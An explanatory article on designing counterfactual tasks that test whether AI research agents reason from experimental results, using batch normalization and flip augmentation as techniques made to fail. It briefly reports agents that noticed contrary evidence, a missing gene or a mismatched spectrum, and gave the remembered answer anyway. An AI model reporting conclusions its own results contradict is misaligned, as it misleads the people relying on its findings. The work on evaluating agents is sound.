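# Counterfactual machine learning tasks in which a well-known technique fails

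## What a counterfactual machine learning task is, and why success on the original proves little

A counterfactual machine learning task is a test for AI research agents in which the tester has changed the problem so that a famous technique no longer helps. A research agent is a language model that writes code, runs experiments, reads the results and chooses what to do next. Benchmarks for these agents mostly score the outcome, either the accuracy of the final model or whether the agent's conclusion matches a published one. Those scores don't show whether the agent chose its technique because of its experimental results or would have chosen it whatever the results were.

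Suppose an agent training an image classifier adds batch normalization, a layer that rescales the signals inside a network using the mean and variance of the current batch of training examples. Accuracy on held-out data rises from 71% to 78% (the figures are invented), and the agent keeps the layer. It may have kept the layer because accuracy rose. Or it may have followed a common practice in the papers, tutorials and code it was trained on, without being influenced by the gain. The code, log and final score can be identical in both cases. The agent's explanation is little help, because written reasoning need not reflect what produced an answer, as Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*.

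A *known technique* is a published method whose success many sources document. The *original task* is the version of the problem in which that technique helps. The *counterfactual variant* is a copy of the original task, with the same instructions and tools, changed so that the technique is useless or harmful. An agent's *prior* is what it expects before it sees any result from the task. A language model acquires most of its prior in pretraining, the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. *Recall* means reaching an answer from the prior rather than from the task's results. *Persistence* means continuing to use a technique after the task's results give evidence against it.

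Recall and persistence are not faults in themselves. A competent engineer would also try batch normalization early, and an agent with no prior would waste most of its budget on bad ideas. But the agent's success does not prove that it can reason from experiments.

### Why one successful run cannot settle it

Zhang and Li state the argument as a proposition about an agent that repeatedly issues a command and receives an observation, then gives an answer. The data can affect the answer only through the observations, while the model's parameters hold what it learned in pretraining. For any complete record of a run, including its answer, there are two possible agents that would both produce that record on the original evidence but would respond differently if the evidence changed.

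The proof constructs two agents that run exactly the same commands on the original data and differ only on some altered version of it, where one switches to the answer that the altered data support and the other keeps its old answer. A grader who sees only the run on the original data receives the same input from both agents and must give them the same score. For the image classifier, one agent would drop batch normalization if it lowered accuracy and the other would keep it, but no grader can tell them apart on a task where batch normalization raises accuracy.

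The proposition is mathematically simple, since one value of a function does not determine its other values, and it does not show how common the unresponsive agent is. It is useful because it rules out some tempting remedies. Reading the whole log instead of the final score does not help, since the two logs are the same, and repeating the run on the original task does not help either.

Zhang and Li also observed an unresponsive agent. In one of their runs, they asked which gene identifies a certain cell type after deleting the correct gene from the dataset. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and named it anyway, and its answer received full marks on the benchmark.

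When an agent drops ideas that scored badly during a research run, that is evidence that it responds to results. But the agent may have had no strong expectations about those ideas to begin with. When a famous technique helps, the result matches what the agent expected, so the run never shows which the agent would follow if the two conflicted. An agent can also choose a technique through what Zhang and Li call selection by elimination, which is neither recall nor a proper test. For example, it might try three other ways of stabilizing training, find that they all work poorly, and settle on batch normalization without comparing it with anything. Its choice would then rest on data about the alternatives, with none about batch normalization itself.

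### How much evidence it takes

The contest between expectation and result has a standard form in probability theory. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, writes it for rival physical laws. For a technique that either helps or fails on a given task, with D standing for the task's results, it reads:

log( P(fails | D) / P(helps | D) ) = log( P(D | fails) / P(D | helps) ) + log( P(fails) / P(helps) )

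The left side is the posterior log-odds, meaning the log-odds, given the results, that the technique fails rather than helps. The first term on the right is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the results fit the hypothesis that the technique fails than the hypothesis that it helps. The last term is the prior log-odds, which are negative when the technique is famous. In that case, failure becomes the more probable hypothesis when the log-likelihood ratio exceeds the absolute value of the prior log-odds.

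Suppose an agent starts out 95% sure that batch normalization helps, so the odds against failure are 19 to 1. Suppose also that each comparison comes out against the technique 80% of the time if the technique fails, and 20% of the time if it helps. Each adverse result then multiplies the odds of failure by four. The probability that the technique fails is 17% after one adverse result, 46% after two and 77% after three. An agent that starts out 99% sure needs a fourth adverse result before failure becomes more likely than not.

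An agent that keeps batch normalization after one bad run may be reasoning well, but one that keeps it after twenty is not, unless its prior was absurdly strong. The original task does not show whether an agent weighs the results, because the results and the prior both favour the technique. An agent that weighed the results would end up more than 95% sure and one that ignored them would stay at 95%, but both would keep the layer. In the counterfactual variant, the results and the prior favour opposite choices, so the agent's choice depends on how much weight it gives the results.

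This holds only if the experiments can provide enough evidence. If the agent can run only one noisy comparison, the log-likelihood ratio in the example cannot exceed 1.39, so even a perfect reasoner would keep the technique and fail the test. A task is *identifiable* when the available experiments are enough to show that the technique fails, and keeping the technique counts against the agent only on an identifiable task. Chauhan similarly argues that if observations cannot distinguish an altered physical law from the textbook one, a wrong answer is not evidence that prior knowledge interfered.

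Nobody can read a language model's prior directly, and Chauhan does not claim to. The equation is useful as a guide to designing tasks that leave the prior as it is and reverse the evidence. It also explains why a freshly generated problem is not enough. In Chauhan's example, a newly simulated orbit still has an answer that is centuries old. Similarly, batch normalization still helps on a new but ordinary image dataset, so an agent can do well without learning anything from the data.

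### Water jars and base-9 arithmetic

The idea is older than language models. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out a quantity of water with three jars. Given jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, one can fill the largest jar, pour off 21, and then pour off 3 twice. Luchins first set a series of problems that this method solved, then problems that had a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the method still works, but so does filling the 23 and pouring off 3. The method fails on one problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, which can be solved by filling the 28 and pouring off 3. Most people who had done the practice series kept using the long method where the shortcut was available, and many got stuck on the problem where the method failed. People who had not done the practice series mostly found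 the shortcut.

The 28-unit jar problem is effectively a counterfactual variant. It looks like the problems before it, but the familiar method fails, and nobody tells the solver about the change. Luchins had an advantage over anyone who tests a language model because he had instilled the habit himself and could compare his subjects with people who lacked it.

In their 2023 paper *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues brought the design to language models. They took eleven tasks that models handle well in their usual form and changed an unstated assumption in each. The altered tasks included addition in base 9 instead of base 10, a version of Python that numbers list positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the starting squares of knights and bishops swapped. The models generally did better than chance under the altered assumptions, but markedly worse than under the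 usual ones. Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions to check whether a model had understood the new rule, so that they could distinguish misunderstanding the rule from being unable to apply it.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) later automated the alteration by having one language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, find the core logical or mathematical rule in a standard problem and change it. In its worked examples, fine-tuned models ignore the premise they were given and answer from memorized knowledge.

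Wu's models and those in the 2025 test were given the new rule in their instructions. A research agent in a counterfactual machine learning task isn't told the rule and has to find out from its own experiments that the usual method no longer works, which puts it closer to Luchins's volunteers. This is harder because the agent must notice the change, but it is also fairer because a plain drop in accuracy is the sort of signal that research agents are supposed to act on.

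### What the cheaper checks can show

Building matched variants takes work, so benchmark designers more often run easier checks for contamination, meaning scores that are too high because the test material appeared in the training data. These checks establish less than they may seem to.

The simplest check for memorization is to disguise the task. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) gave agents 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, and counted how often an attempt reached the standard of a human medal. They then rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name and every mention of Kaggle but keeping the key information. GPT-4o, running in a search program called AIDE, won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the disguised ones. The researchers also measured how familiar the underlying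 model was with each competition's web page and most popular discussion posts, using the probability it assigned to their text, and found that familiarity did not correlate with the score.

Both results are reasonably reassuring about memory of a particular competition, though the standard errors (0.6 and 1.0 points) leave room for a true drop of about two points, or a quarter of the medals. They do not measure memory of techniques. An agent that reads a disguised description of an image classification contest still knows that it has to classify images, and it can apply everything it has learned about doing so. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the reuse of high-level strategies is difficult to detect, and they make no guarantees about later models. They also observed that agents did well on competitions that well-known approaches can solve but struggled to recover from missteps, as one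 would expect if the agents relied heavily on prior knowledge.

Later agents win medals far more often, and their code has had a stronger check for copying. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested Malena, an agent that works in a single long coding session with few extra tools. Using the GLM 5.2 model, it won medals at a rate of 62.5% on 30 of the MLE-bench competitions. They compared its code with 1,350 real solutions to those competitions, measuring what share of the smaller file in each pair also appeared in the other. They flagged a pair only if both this share and the longest matching stretch exceeded the 95th percentile for pairs of separately written real solutions. They flagged none of the 924,750 pairs. A second comparison, which used numerical representations of the code instead of its literal text, also found no unusual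 similarity among the closest pairs.

That is good evidence that Malena did not copy. But batch normalization takes one line of code to call, and an agent can recall the idea entirely from memory and still write a program that resembles nobody's notebook. Brilliantov and colleagues' traces show the same ambiguity. Late in its runs, Malena sometimes turned to pseudo-labeling, a technique familiar from Kaggle in which a model's predictions on unlabeled data serve as extra training labels. On one competition it arrived at the same version of the technique with two different language models, which Brilliantov and colleagues call independent rediscovery. No run of the other systems they analysed on that competition used it, so it was hardly an automatic choice, but two models trained on the same Kaggle forums would also converge on it.

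In a more telling trace from another competition, Malena retrained a model with a new round of pseudo-labels, saw its validation score go from 0.7199 to 0.7212, and submitted the result. It had also raised the number of training passes from three to four in the same step, so the comparison could not show which change had helped. The run also gives no evidence of whether Malena would have given up pseudo-labeling if the score had dropped.

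Brilliantov and colleagues also argue that if the solutions were memorized, a model that answers in a single reply should do about as well as one that can run code. In their experiments, the single-reply model did much worse. This is evidence against memorized solutions, but weaker evidence against memorized techniques, because an agent that has chosen its method in advance still needs to inspect the data, fix crashes and get the file formats right, and all of that is easier when it can run code.

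### Splitting by date, and the argument from execution

The remaining common check compares tasks from before and after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, applied it to research proper. Their agents receive a research question from a published paper on the behaviour of language models, without its methods or conclusions, and have to design experiments, run them and state a finding. A language model then compares the agent's claims with the published ones and computes an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when the agent's claims are mostly right and also cover most of the published ones. Wang and colleagues split the tasks by difficulty as well as by date, since older papers might simply be easier. They ran two models in the same agent program, OpenHands:

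| Model | Difficulty | F1, papers before the cutoff | F1, papers after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2 tasks) | 42.1 (5 tasks) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5 tasks) | 33.6 (8 tasks) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2 tasks) | 24.8 (8 tasks) |
| gpt-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6 tasks) | 61.6 (1 task) |
| gpt-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7 tasks) | 23.1 (6 tasks) |
| gpt-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5 tasks) | 31.0 (5 tasks) |

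The older papers have no consistent advantage. Each cell has only one to eight tasks, so the comparison could miss a sizeable effect, and Wang and colleagues claim only that there is no strong signal. The method cannot be applied to known techniques at all, because a technique is known when many people have written about it, which always places it before the cutoff.

Wang and colleagues' second defence is that even an agent that has seen the source paper must still write correct code, execute it and draw its conclusions from the actual output. If they are right, the form of the task already limits what recall can achieve, which is a serious challenge to the case for counterfactual variants. The low scores lend this some support. The best agent reached an average F1 of 46.7, and an agent that could simply recite the published findings should have done better.

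Agents have to produce output, but the scoring does not require that their conclusions follow from it. Wang and colleagues found that errors in forming conclusions, such as unsupported or overgeneralized claims, were among the main causes of failure. However, their error analysis traced only false claims and missed findings back through the logs. If an agent remembered a correct claim that its own experiments did not support, the claim would have counted as a success and the analysis would not have examined it.

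Other work confirms that an agent can run an experiment and still disregard the result. Zhang and Li's agent ran its code, found the gene missing and named it anyway. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) documents a similar case in chemistry. An agent trying to identify a molecule proposed a structure that implied a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured spectrum had a signal from three. The agent noted the discrepancy and kept the structure as its final answer. These are single cases from other sciences, so they don't show how often a machine learning agent would do the same.

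The tasks in *FIRE-Bench* are also original tasks in the sense defined above. A competent experiment on one of them should reproduce the published finding, so an agent should reach the same conclusion from memory as from the evidence. A proper test of Wang and colleagues' argument would need a task in which a competent experiment contradicts the paper. The argument is even weaker for agents that only have to raise a score, since the only conclusion they need to draw from their results is which file to submit.

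No benchmark published by late 2026 appears to pair a task where a famous machine learning technique works with a matched variant where it fails, and report how research agents behave on both. The nearest work is in other sciences, where Zhang and Li edit biological data and Chauhan alters the laws of simulated physics. Machine learning researchers have documented many settings where famous techniques, including batch normalization, fail. A designer could build variants from these settings, but no one has yet measured how agents would behave on them.

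## Batch normalization in a task where it fails

Batch normalization suits a counterfactual variant because researchers have measured where it helps and where it fails, and the only difference between the two cases can be which images the network processes together. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, does slightly better with batch normalization than with its closest substitute when each batch holds 32 random images, but about ten percentage points worse when each batch holds two.

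### How the layer works

An image network passes its input through many layers, each of which computes a set of intermediate values, or activations. These come in channels, and one channel holds the responses of one learned filter at every position in the image. At each training step the network processes a batch of examples, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that batch. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed a layer that takes the mean μ and variance σ² of each channel over the current batch and converts every activation x:

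x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. After the first line, the channel has mean 0 and variance 1 over the batch. The second line multiplies by a scale γ and adds an offset β. The network learns both along with its weights, so it can restore the original values if they work best.

During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch. At test time, the label of a photograph should not depend on which other photographs arrive with it, so Ioffe and Szegedy replaced μ and σ² after training with fixed estimates for the whole training set. Most software gets these estimates from a running average, for example by keeping 90% of the old value after each training step and adding 10% of the new batch's value.

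Batch normalization uses the batch's own statistics in training and stored averages at test time, because using the stored averages in training makes the network unstable. If a training step raises all of a channel's activations by a constant, the normalization subtracts the constant again, so the error stays the same and the next step raises the activations further. Ioffe and Szegedy saw models blow up in this way when they computed the normalization outside the training step. Much of the trouble described below comes from the difference between the batch and stored statistics.

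The layer became standard because it made training much faster. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, Ioffe and Szegedy's baseline network needed 31 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Adding the layer alone cut this to 13.3 million. Also raising the learning rate fivefold and making several other changes cut it to 2.1 million. Without the layer, the same increase in learning rate sent the weights to infinity. Wu and Johnson note in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) that nearly all leading convolutional networks, the standard design for images, included the layer by then.

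Wu and Johnson also say that ordinary batch normalization does well when batches have a suitable, fixed size and consist of independent random draws from a single dataset, and when the test data resemble the training data. A task designer can break any of these conditions without changing the network. The best-documented failures come from the size of the batch and how it is drawn.

### Too few images in a batch

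A batch gives only an estimate of a channel's true variance, and a small batch gives a poor one. Wu and Johnson derive the size of the error for any distribution. For activations with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and one value per image in a batch of B images, the standard deviation of the estimate, as a fraction of the true variance, is

√(2 / (B − 1))

For a batch of 32 this is 0.25, so the estimate is typically off by about a quarter. For a batch of two it is 1.41, so the typical error is larger than the quantity being estimated. In addition, subtracting the mean of two different values and dividing by their standard deviation always gives −1 and +1. The pair 0.1 and 0.2 produces the same output as the pair 5 and 900, so the next layer's input shows which image had the larger value but not by how much.

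Batch normalization does better in convolutional layers than this formula suggests, because it pools the statistics over every position in the image as well as over the batch. But neighbouring positions resemble each other, so the pooling helps less than the number of positions implies.

Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, measured the effect by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with eight GPUs, each computing its own statistics, and varying the number of images per GPU. They compared batch normalization with their alternative, group normalization, which splits the channels of a single image into groups and normalizes each group by its own mean and variance. Group normalization doesn't use other images, so it works the same way in training and at test time. The table lists their error rates beside the formula's values.

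| Images per GPU | Relative error of the variance estimate | Error with batch normalization | Error with group normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.25 | 23.6% | 24.1% |
| 16 | 0.37 | 23.7% | 24.2% |
| 8 | 0.53 | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 0.82 | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 34.7% | 24.1% |

In these runs, fewer images per GPU also meant fewer images per weight update, so the smaller update batches might have caused some of the damage. *Batch Renormalization* (Ioffe, 2017) avoided this problem by using 1,600 images for every update and normalizing them in groups of either 32 or 4. Accuracy on ImageNet was 78.3% with groups of 32 and 74.2% with groups of 4, and training also took longer with the smaller groups.

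The difference between the layer's training and inference modes explains much of the lost accuracy. Wu and Johnson trained a ResNet-50 with two images per normalization batch, and its error was 35.5% with the usual running averages. Recomputing the stored statistics after training, without changing the weights, reduced the error to 32.0%. In a related experiment, they trained with two images per batch for 80 epochs (passes through the data), then froze the statistics and trained for 20 more. The error was 25.2%, close to the 24.1% that group normalization reached in Wu and He's differently tuned runs, so the weights learned from tiny batches were evidently of some use.

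The same gap causes problems in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by acting. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) describes networks that acted with stored statistics and learned with batch statistics. Training became severely unstable, and in some environments the reward collapsed. The stored statistics fell out of date because the network encountered different situations as its behaviour changed.

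### One class in a batch

Large batches do not help if the images in them are too similar. Suppose a single feature separates cats from dogs well, averaging +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. Suppose also that training batches alternate between all cats and all dogs.

The layer subtracts 1 in a batch of cats and −1 in a batch of dogs, and divides by 0.5 in both. Both classes come out with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so later layers can no longer use the feature to tell them apart. A larger batch removes the difference more exactly, because it gives a better estimate of the mean of one class.

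At test time, the layer uses a stored mean close to 0, halfway between the classes. The stored variance, in the method of Ioffe and Szegedy, is the average variance within a batch, which is 0.25. Dividing by its square root, 0.5, turns the class means into +2 and −2. In training, the later layers received values near +2 or −2 only from extreme examples of either class, but now each class is centred on one of these values.

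With mixed batches, the variance would also include the distance between the classes, making it 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The class means would become about +0.89 and −0.89 in both training and testing. Wu and Johnson recommend estimating the stored variance by adding the variance of the batch means to the average variance within batches. Here that would give 1.25 and correct the test values to ±0.89. But it could not repair the later layers, which were trained on a feature with the class difference removed.

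The example uses one feature, and a real network has thousands. Other properties, such as the shape of a distribution rather than its mean, can still carry information about the class through the layer, so the arithmetic does not predict exactly how far accuracy will fall. Several experiments show that the fall can be large:

- *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning* (2019) divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among five partitions with two classes each. The partitions combined their gradients at every step, so each update drew on all ten classes, and only the normalization was confined to two. A 20-layer ResNet with batch normalization ended up 39% less accurate than with randomly divided data.
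- Ioffe built ImageNet batches of 32 from 16 randomly chosen classes with two images each. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 67%. The network had adapted to a pattern that exists only in the training batches, where each image usually has a partner with the same label.
- Wu and Johnson studied the part of an object detector that classifies regions cut from a photograph. When all the regions in a batch came from the same photograph, adding batch normalization gave a score of 30.7, against 41.1 with no normalization at all. Shuffling the regions between GPUs raised the score to 41.7.

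In *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, Pfahler and Morik (2021) trained on single-class batches so that they could attribute each weight update to one class. They saw that batch normalization would force apart values in these batches that ought to be similar, so they added "ghost samples" from all classes, which contribute to the mean and variance but not to the error. With 40 ghost samples in each batch of 128, their network reached 82% on CIFAR-10. They don't report a run without ghost samples, so the result shows that the method is workable but not how much the ghost samples helped.

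### A memory limit as a counterfactual variant

The tasks in this section and the next are constructed examples. Nobody has reported running research agents on them, and the expected results come from the experiments above.

In the original task, the agent must train the most accurate image classifier it can within a fixed computing budget. The starting code contains a convolutional network without normalization and a data loader that passes 32 random images at a time through the network. The optimizer updates the weights after each pass. In the counterfactual variant, the images are larger and only two fit in memory at once, so the code adds up the gradients from 16 passes before each update.

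With this technique, gradient accumulation, the small batches harm only networks that use batch normalization. If a network processes each image separately, the average gradient over 16 pairs equals the gradient over one batch of 32, apart from rounding. A network with group normalization therefore has the same optimization problem whether the images arrive two at a time or 32 at a time. Gradient accumulation does not help batch normalization, as Wu and Johnson point out, because the layer still computes its statistics from two images.

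The designer fixes the loader, the single GPU and the evaluation script, which classifies test images one at a time. This prevents the network from using statistics from a batch of test images. Wu and Johnson found that a network trained with tiny batches does much better if it can also use batch statistics at test time. The agent may change the network, the normalization, the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of epochs. The instructions are identical in the two tasks. They give the goal and the budget and forbid changes to the loader and the evaluation script, but do not mention normalization. The agent can find the number of images per pass by reading the code or printing the shape of a batch.

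Comparing two runs that differ only in the normalization layer should lead the agent to drop plain batch normalization. Wu and He's figures suggest a gap of about ten points. In *Geometry, Not Statistics*, Zaied (2026) reports standard deviations of about 0.1 to 0.6 points across repeated runs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, so a ten-point gap would be obvious in a single comparison. A limit of eight images would produce a gap of about 0.8 points, which a single comparison could easily miss, so the agent might not be able to identify that variant on a small budget.

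A poor score without a comparison is weaker evidence that batch normalization is the problem. On an unfamiliar dataset, the agent doesn't know what accuracy to expect, so it might reasonably blame a score of 65% on the learning rate. If it never compares batch normalization with anything, it has failed to run the obvious experiment, but it has not yet persisted with the technique despite the evidence.

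Wu and He's table also supplies a *null variant*, a version of the task with a similar change that doesn't alter the technique's effect. With the memory limit set to 16 images, batch normalization stays half a point ahead of group normalization. An agent that abandons batch normalization as readily at 16 images as at two is reacting to the presence of a memory limit and not to its results.

The scoring has to allow for an agent that repairs batch normalization instead of replacing it. Wu and Johnson's network recovered most of its accuracy when they froze the statistics for the last 20 epochs. Ioffe's batch renormalization, which corrects the batch statistics towards the running averages during training, raised accuracy with groups of four from 74.2% to 76.5%. An agent that finds either solution has responded to the evidence, even if its final code still mentions batch normalization. Persistence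 here means submitting the plain layer after a comparison in which it did worse.

Before running any agent, the designer needs a *reference check* to confirm what the evidence in the variant supports. The check should include a serious attempt to tune batch normalization, because Wu and He kept most settings unchanged as they reduced the batch size. It should also test the substitute, group normalization, which is usually safe. However, in a single-seed experiment on an artificially coloured version of CIFAR-10, *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) reports 50.5% for a ResNet-18 with group normalization and 69.8% for the same network with no normalization. If both options fail in the variant, an agent that keeps batch normalization may have found nothing better.

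### A streaming order as a counterfactual variant

To produce the single-class failure, the designer keeps the batch size at 32 images but changes the order in which the images arrive. The data come from ten sites. The loader takes a batch from each site in turn, and the training loop updates the weights after all ten batches. Each site holds a random sample of the whole dataset in the original task, but images of only one class in the counterfactual variant.

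Real data can be skewed in this way. *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning* collected photographs of mammals by region and found that Oceania accounted for 92% of the kangaroos, after adjusting for the number of photographs from each region.

The task must combine the gradients from all ten sites before each weight update. If the images were instead sorted by class and the weights updated after every batch, each update would push the network towards a single answer, and even a network without normalization would train badly. The agent could not then tell whether batch normalization or the order of the images caused the failure. Sorting the whole dataset would also distort the stored statistics. In the example of cats and dogs, if all the dogs came last, the running mean would end near −1, and the test values would average about +4 for cats and 0 for dogs.

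The agent may change the network and the training settings, as before, but may not reorder the images or mix sites within a pass. The instructions say that the data arrive from ten sites in turn but not what each site holds, which the agent can learn by printing the labels of one batch. In the null variant, the ten sites have somewhat different numbers of images, but every site has images of every class, so batch normalization should work normally.

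Several of the usual responses to a weak result should fail here. In the cats-and-dogs example, a larger batch makes the normalization remove the class difference more precisely, and longer training only trains the later layers further on the wrong inputs. An agent might remember that batch normalization works poorly with small batches, which is true but isn't the problem here. It would suggest the real cause if the network did much better without the layer, or if its accuracy on a batch from one site differed greatly from its accuracy on the same images classified one at a time. Neither experiment needs much compute.

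Group normalization should still work. In *The Non-IID Data Quagmire*, a small network that used it reached 79.2% on the divided data, as good as on randomly divided data. If the rules let the agent keep a few images from every site in memory, it could also use Pfahler and Morik's ghost samples. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) tested other modifications on batches of non-independent images, and in many cases they halved the layer's error rate. *Diagnosing Batch Normalization in Class Incremental Learning* (2022), which concerns classes that arrive one group after another, also keeps the layer but changes how it updates its statistics. The designer has to decide in advance which of these the rules permit, since forbidding every repair would make the task test whether the agent knows one particular substitute instead of how it uses evidence.

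The failures in both variants are published, which is a problem because an agent might recall them as easily as it recalls that batch normalization usually helps.

### Networks without normalization

The variants work only if the agent's prior favours batch normalization, and recent research has made that prior less certain. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) looks for functions that can replace normalization layers. Each acts on one activation at a time and needs no mean or variance, and some outperformed normalization layers in Transformers, the design behind most language models. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) starts training with the usual layers and gradually removes selected ones. Transformers mostly use normalization methods that don't depend on the batch, so the variants should use a convolutional image network, where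 batch normalization has been the default.

Zaied replaced batch normalization in a ResNet-18 with a learned function of each activation, also changed the activation function, and trained on CIFAR-100 with different batch sizes. With 512 images per batch, the network with batch normalization reached 82.15% accuracy and his reached 83.25%. With eight images, they reached 67.90% and 80.69%. With one image, the network with batch normalization reached 1.10%, about the same as guessing, while his reached 76.23%. The results for batches of four or fewer come from single runs, and Zaied did not include group normalization in the batch-size comparison. But the drop at small batch sizes is far larger than the variation between runs, so a task designer can reproduce the failure on CIFAR-100, which takes much less compute than ImageNet.

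These alternatives create a problem for scoring. Group normalization is only half a point worse than batch normalization in Wu and He's original setting, and the two were practically tied in Zaied's three-run comparison on CIFAR-100 (80.75% and 80.68%). An agent that always chose group normalization, without looking at any results, would do well on the original task and on both variants. The test would not reveal that this agent was as unresponsive as one that always chose batch normalization. The designer should first run each agent several times on the original task, and interpret the variant only for agents that usually choose batch normalization there. Testing the others requires a different known technique.

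The published agent result closest to these variants comes from *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), whose agent ran 101 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. One of its successful changes was QK-norm, a known technique that normalizes the queries and keys in a Transformer's attention mechanism. It stabilized training and allowed a 20% larger batch. The paper notes that the agent's changes are broadly consistent with recent advances in training recipes and takes this as a sign that the agent was exploring sensibly, but an agent that recalled those recipes would have made the same changes.

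## Data augmentation in a task where it destroys the labels

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its examples as well as the originals. The most familiar alteration for images is the random horizontal flip. Each time the training program loads a photograph, it mirrors it left to right with some probability, usually 0.5, and keeps the label. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) lists flips at this rate in the standard preparation of both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A designer makes flips fail by changing what the labels record, whereas the batch normalization variants changed which images the network processes together.

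### The assumption behind a flip

Let x be an image, y its label and g a transformation, so that gx is the transformed image. Giving gx the label of x is correct if

p(y | gx) = p(y | x)

For data augmentation to be valid, every label must be as probable after the transformation as before it. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so flipping ordinary photographs adds correctly labeled examples with almost no extra work. It also removes chance patterns in the sample. If 30 of 40 training photographs of horses show the animal facing left, a network may start to use the direction as a clue, and adding flipped copies makes both directions equally common. Cubuk and colleagues note that flips help on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because the two datasets have different symmetries.

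The assumption can fail in more than one way. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of digits rotated by 180 degrees. A 0 is still a 0, a 6 becomes a 9, and a 4 becomes a shape that is not a digit. The equation holds for the 0 and fails for the 6. It can't be checked for the 4, because the rotated shape never occurs in the data.

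Experiments with transformed images that never occur in the real data have had mixed results. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, trained networks to tell how far three toy ducks had turned between two pictures. Adding rotated copies improved accuracy even where no real picture looked like the copies, but lowered it in the version where a rotation could change the correct answer. *MOO* (2026), a study of recognizing individual cows, found that flips made almost no difference to networks trained on one flank, although a mirrored left flank shows a pattern absent from the cow's right flank. But in a robot task built by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, where the mirrored scene never occurred, a network forced to answer a mirrored scene with the mirrored action succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for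 an ordinary network. A designer who wants a predictable failure would do better to copy the case of the 6, where the transformation turns a member of one class into a member of another.

### Two mirror pairs among ten classes

This task, like the batch normalization variants, is a constructed example. In the original task, the agent trains a classifier on photographs of ten equally common kinds of product. The counterfactual variant keeps six of these classes and replaces the other four with left shoes, right shoes, left gloves and right gloves. Both tasks have the same number of images, the same computing budget and the same starting code, which uses no augmentation. The evaluation script never flips the test images.

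The mirror image of a left shoe looks like a right shoe. With flips at probability 0.5, half of the left shoes in training look like right shoes but keep the label "left shoe", and the reverse happens to half of the right shoes. Among all the training pictures that look like left shoes, half now carry each label. The network can learn that a picture shows a shoe, but it can only guess the side. If a perfect classifier could reach 100% without flips, the best expected accuracy with them is

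0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

Wang, Park and colleagues proved a general form of this ceiling for networks that must give an image and its transformed copies the same answer. For each image, let p be the share of the most common correct label among the image and its copies, and let c_p be the fraction of images with that value of p. Then

accuracy ≤ Σ c_p · p

In the duck task where rotation could change the answer, the best possible accuracy was 100% on a quarter of the cases and 50% on the rest, or 62.5% overall. The trained network reached that accuracy.

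An ordinary network trained with flips can give an image and its mirror image different answers. But at a flip probability of 0.5, its training data contain no information about which orientation belongs to which label, so the same ceiling applies to its accuracy on new images. A large network can score well above 80% on the training images by memorizing individual photographs, so an agent that looks only at training accuracy could miss the problem.

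If the flip probability is q, a fraction 1 − q of the training pictures that look like left shoes carry the correct label. The consequences are easy to work out:

| Flip probability | Correct labels among pictures that look like left shoes | Wrong labels in the whole training set | Best possible test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
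| 1 | 0% | 40% | 60% |

At any probability below 0.5, the correct label is still the most common one, so the best possible classifier makes no mistakes. A real network learns from a limited number of images and would probably do worse with a quarter of the labels wrong in four of its classes. The designer should test this before running agents, because an agent that lowers the probability to 0.25 may recover much of the accuracy without finding the cause.

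In a close parallel, Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared an ordinary network for classifying printed digits with one that had to give the same answer whether a digit was upright, mirrored or rotated by quarter-turns. Overall accuracy fell from 96.62% to 92.5% with this constraint. Accuracy on the digit 6 fell from 94.93% to 63.08%, and on 9 from 96.13% to 76.17%, while no other digit lost more than 0.2 points. The constrained network's theoretical ceiling was 90%. They suspect it exceeded this because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. Photographs of shoes could contain similar clues. For example, a network could use reversed lettering on a logo to detect that an image had been flipped, then work out the correct side. The designer should remove such clues or measure the ceiling directly.

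### What the average hides

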